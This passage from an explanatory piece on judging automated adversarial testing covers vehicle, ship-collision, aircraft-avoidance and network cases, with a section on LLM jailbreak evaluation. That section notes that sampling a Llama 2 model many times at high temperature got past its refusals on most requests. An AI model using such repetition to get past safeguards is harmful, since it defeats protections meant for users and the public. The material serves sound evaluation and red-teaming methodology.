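With the sensors on for both, MORLOT's lead disappeared. Giamattei and colleagues then trained a neural-network tester solely to make the car hit the vehicle in front. On two routes, it caused about twice as many of these collisions as random testing did. It caused fewer on the left turn, where it learned to stay close to the car without causing a crash.

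Judges that grade language models' replies can create the same kind of bias. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models actually fail half the time each, and the judge grades 80% of each model's replies correctly. The measured failure rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

#### Equal budgets, including training

One jailbreak method can outperform another just because it gets more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study in which one method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method drew 392 replies to each request and submitted the one that looked most successful, while the second drew only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

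An untrained baseline should therefore get as many tries as the trained attacker. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were not really harmful, but repetition alone was clearly a strong baseline.

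Training an attacker also uses up attempts. Each attacker in the ship study trained for 10 million decisions, with at most ten per voyage, so its training took at least a million voyages. Each training run lasted about five to seven days on average. An untrained search could have used the same number of voyages to try each of the 100 traffic cases 10,000 times, but the study did not include one.

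A tester who wants to find many failures can spread the effort of training an attacker over all of them. Suppose training takes as much effort as 90,000 test runs, and the trained attacker then needs 10 runs per failure, compared with 100 for a hand-made method. The attacker saves 90 runs per failure, so it makes up for its training after 1,000 failures. If the owner changes the system before then, the tester may have to start again.

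#### New targets, repeated runs and different failures

The researchers scored the ship attackers on the 100 cases used to train them. When they changed the collision-avoidance system to turn left instead of right, the best attacker's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. Further training on both versions raised it to 55%. A fair test should use targets the attacker hasn't seen, but it should also include the result after retraining, since a real attacker can retrain too.

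A single training run can be misleading. In the first run, an attacker with a memory of earlier moves caused 68 collisions, and a similar one without memory caused 58. Over five runs, they averaged 66.8 and 65.2.

Success rates also have to include unfinished runs. If a method finishes on 60 of 100 targets and breaks 54 of them, its success rate is 90% on the targets it finished but 54% overall. *NetBreaker* evaluates attacks on networks on four dimensions, one of which is applicability and computational efficiency.

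Finally, testers should count distinct failures as well as successful attacks. An attacker that finds one flaw 500 times is less useful to the owner than one that finds five flaws once each. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides its search of a language model between looking for new kinds of failure and testing variations on those it has found. The variations help to show whether a failure is a fluke or part of a pattern.

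### Why keep fixed tests?

A trained attacker that keeps improving is a poor way to measure a model's progress. If attackers break 30% of scenarios on both last year's model and this year's, and the attackers improved in the meantime, the model probably did too, but nobody can say by how much. Running the same stored attacks on both models removes the attacker's improvement from the comparison. Testers still have to name the test when they report the result. Hu and colleagues make the same point about networks, where "92% connected" means nothing until the tester says what kind of damage the network has suffered.

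Fixed tests are also easy to repeat after every update, so they can catch an old flaw that has returned. A search can supply new tests for this purpose. For example, Lee and colleagues' tree search saves the random seeds that led to each failure, so engineers can replay the failure exactly.

A replay can make a new version look safer than it is, though. If the new version reacts differently early in an encounter, the stored disturbances may no longer cause a failure, even though slightly different ones would. Lee and colleagues therefore also ran a search on two systems at once, rewarding it for making one fail while the other stayed safe. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed, spread across 10 encounters, and 39 on which only the older TCAS failed, spread across 22.
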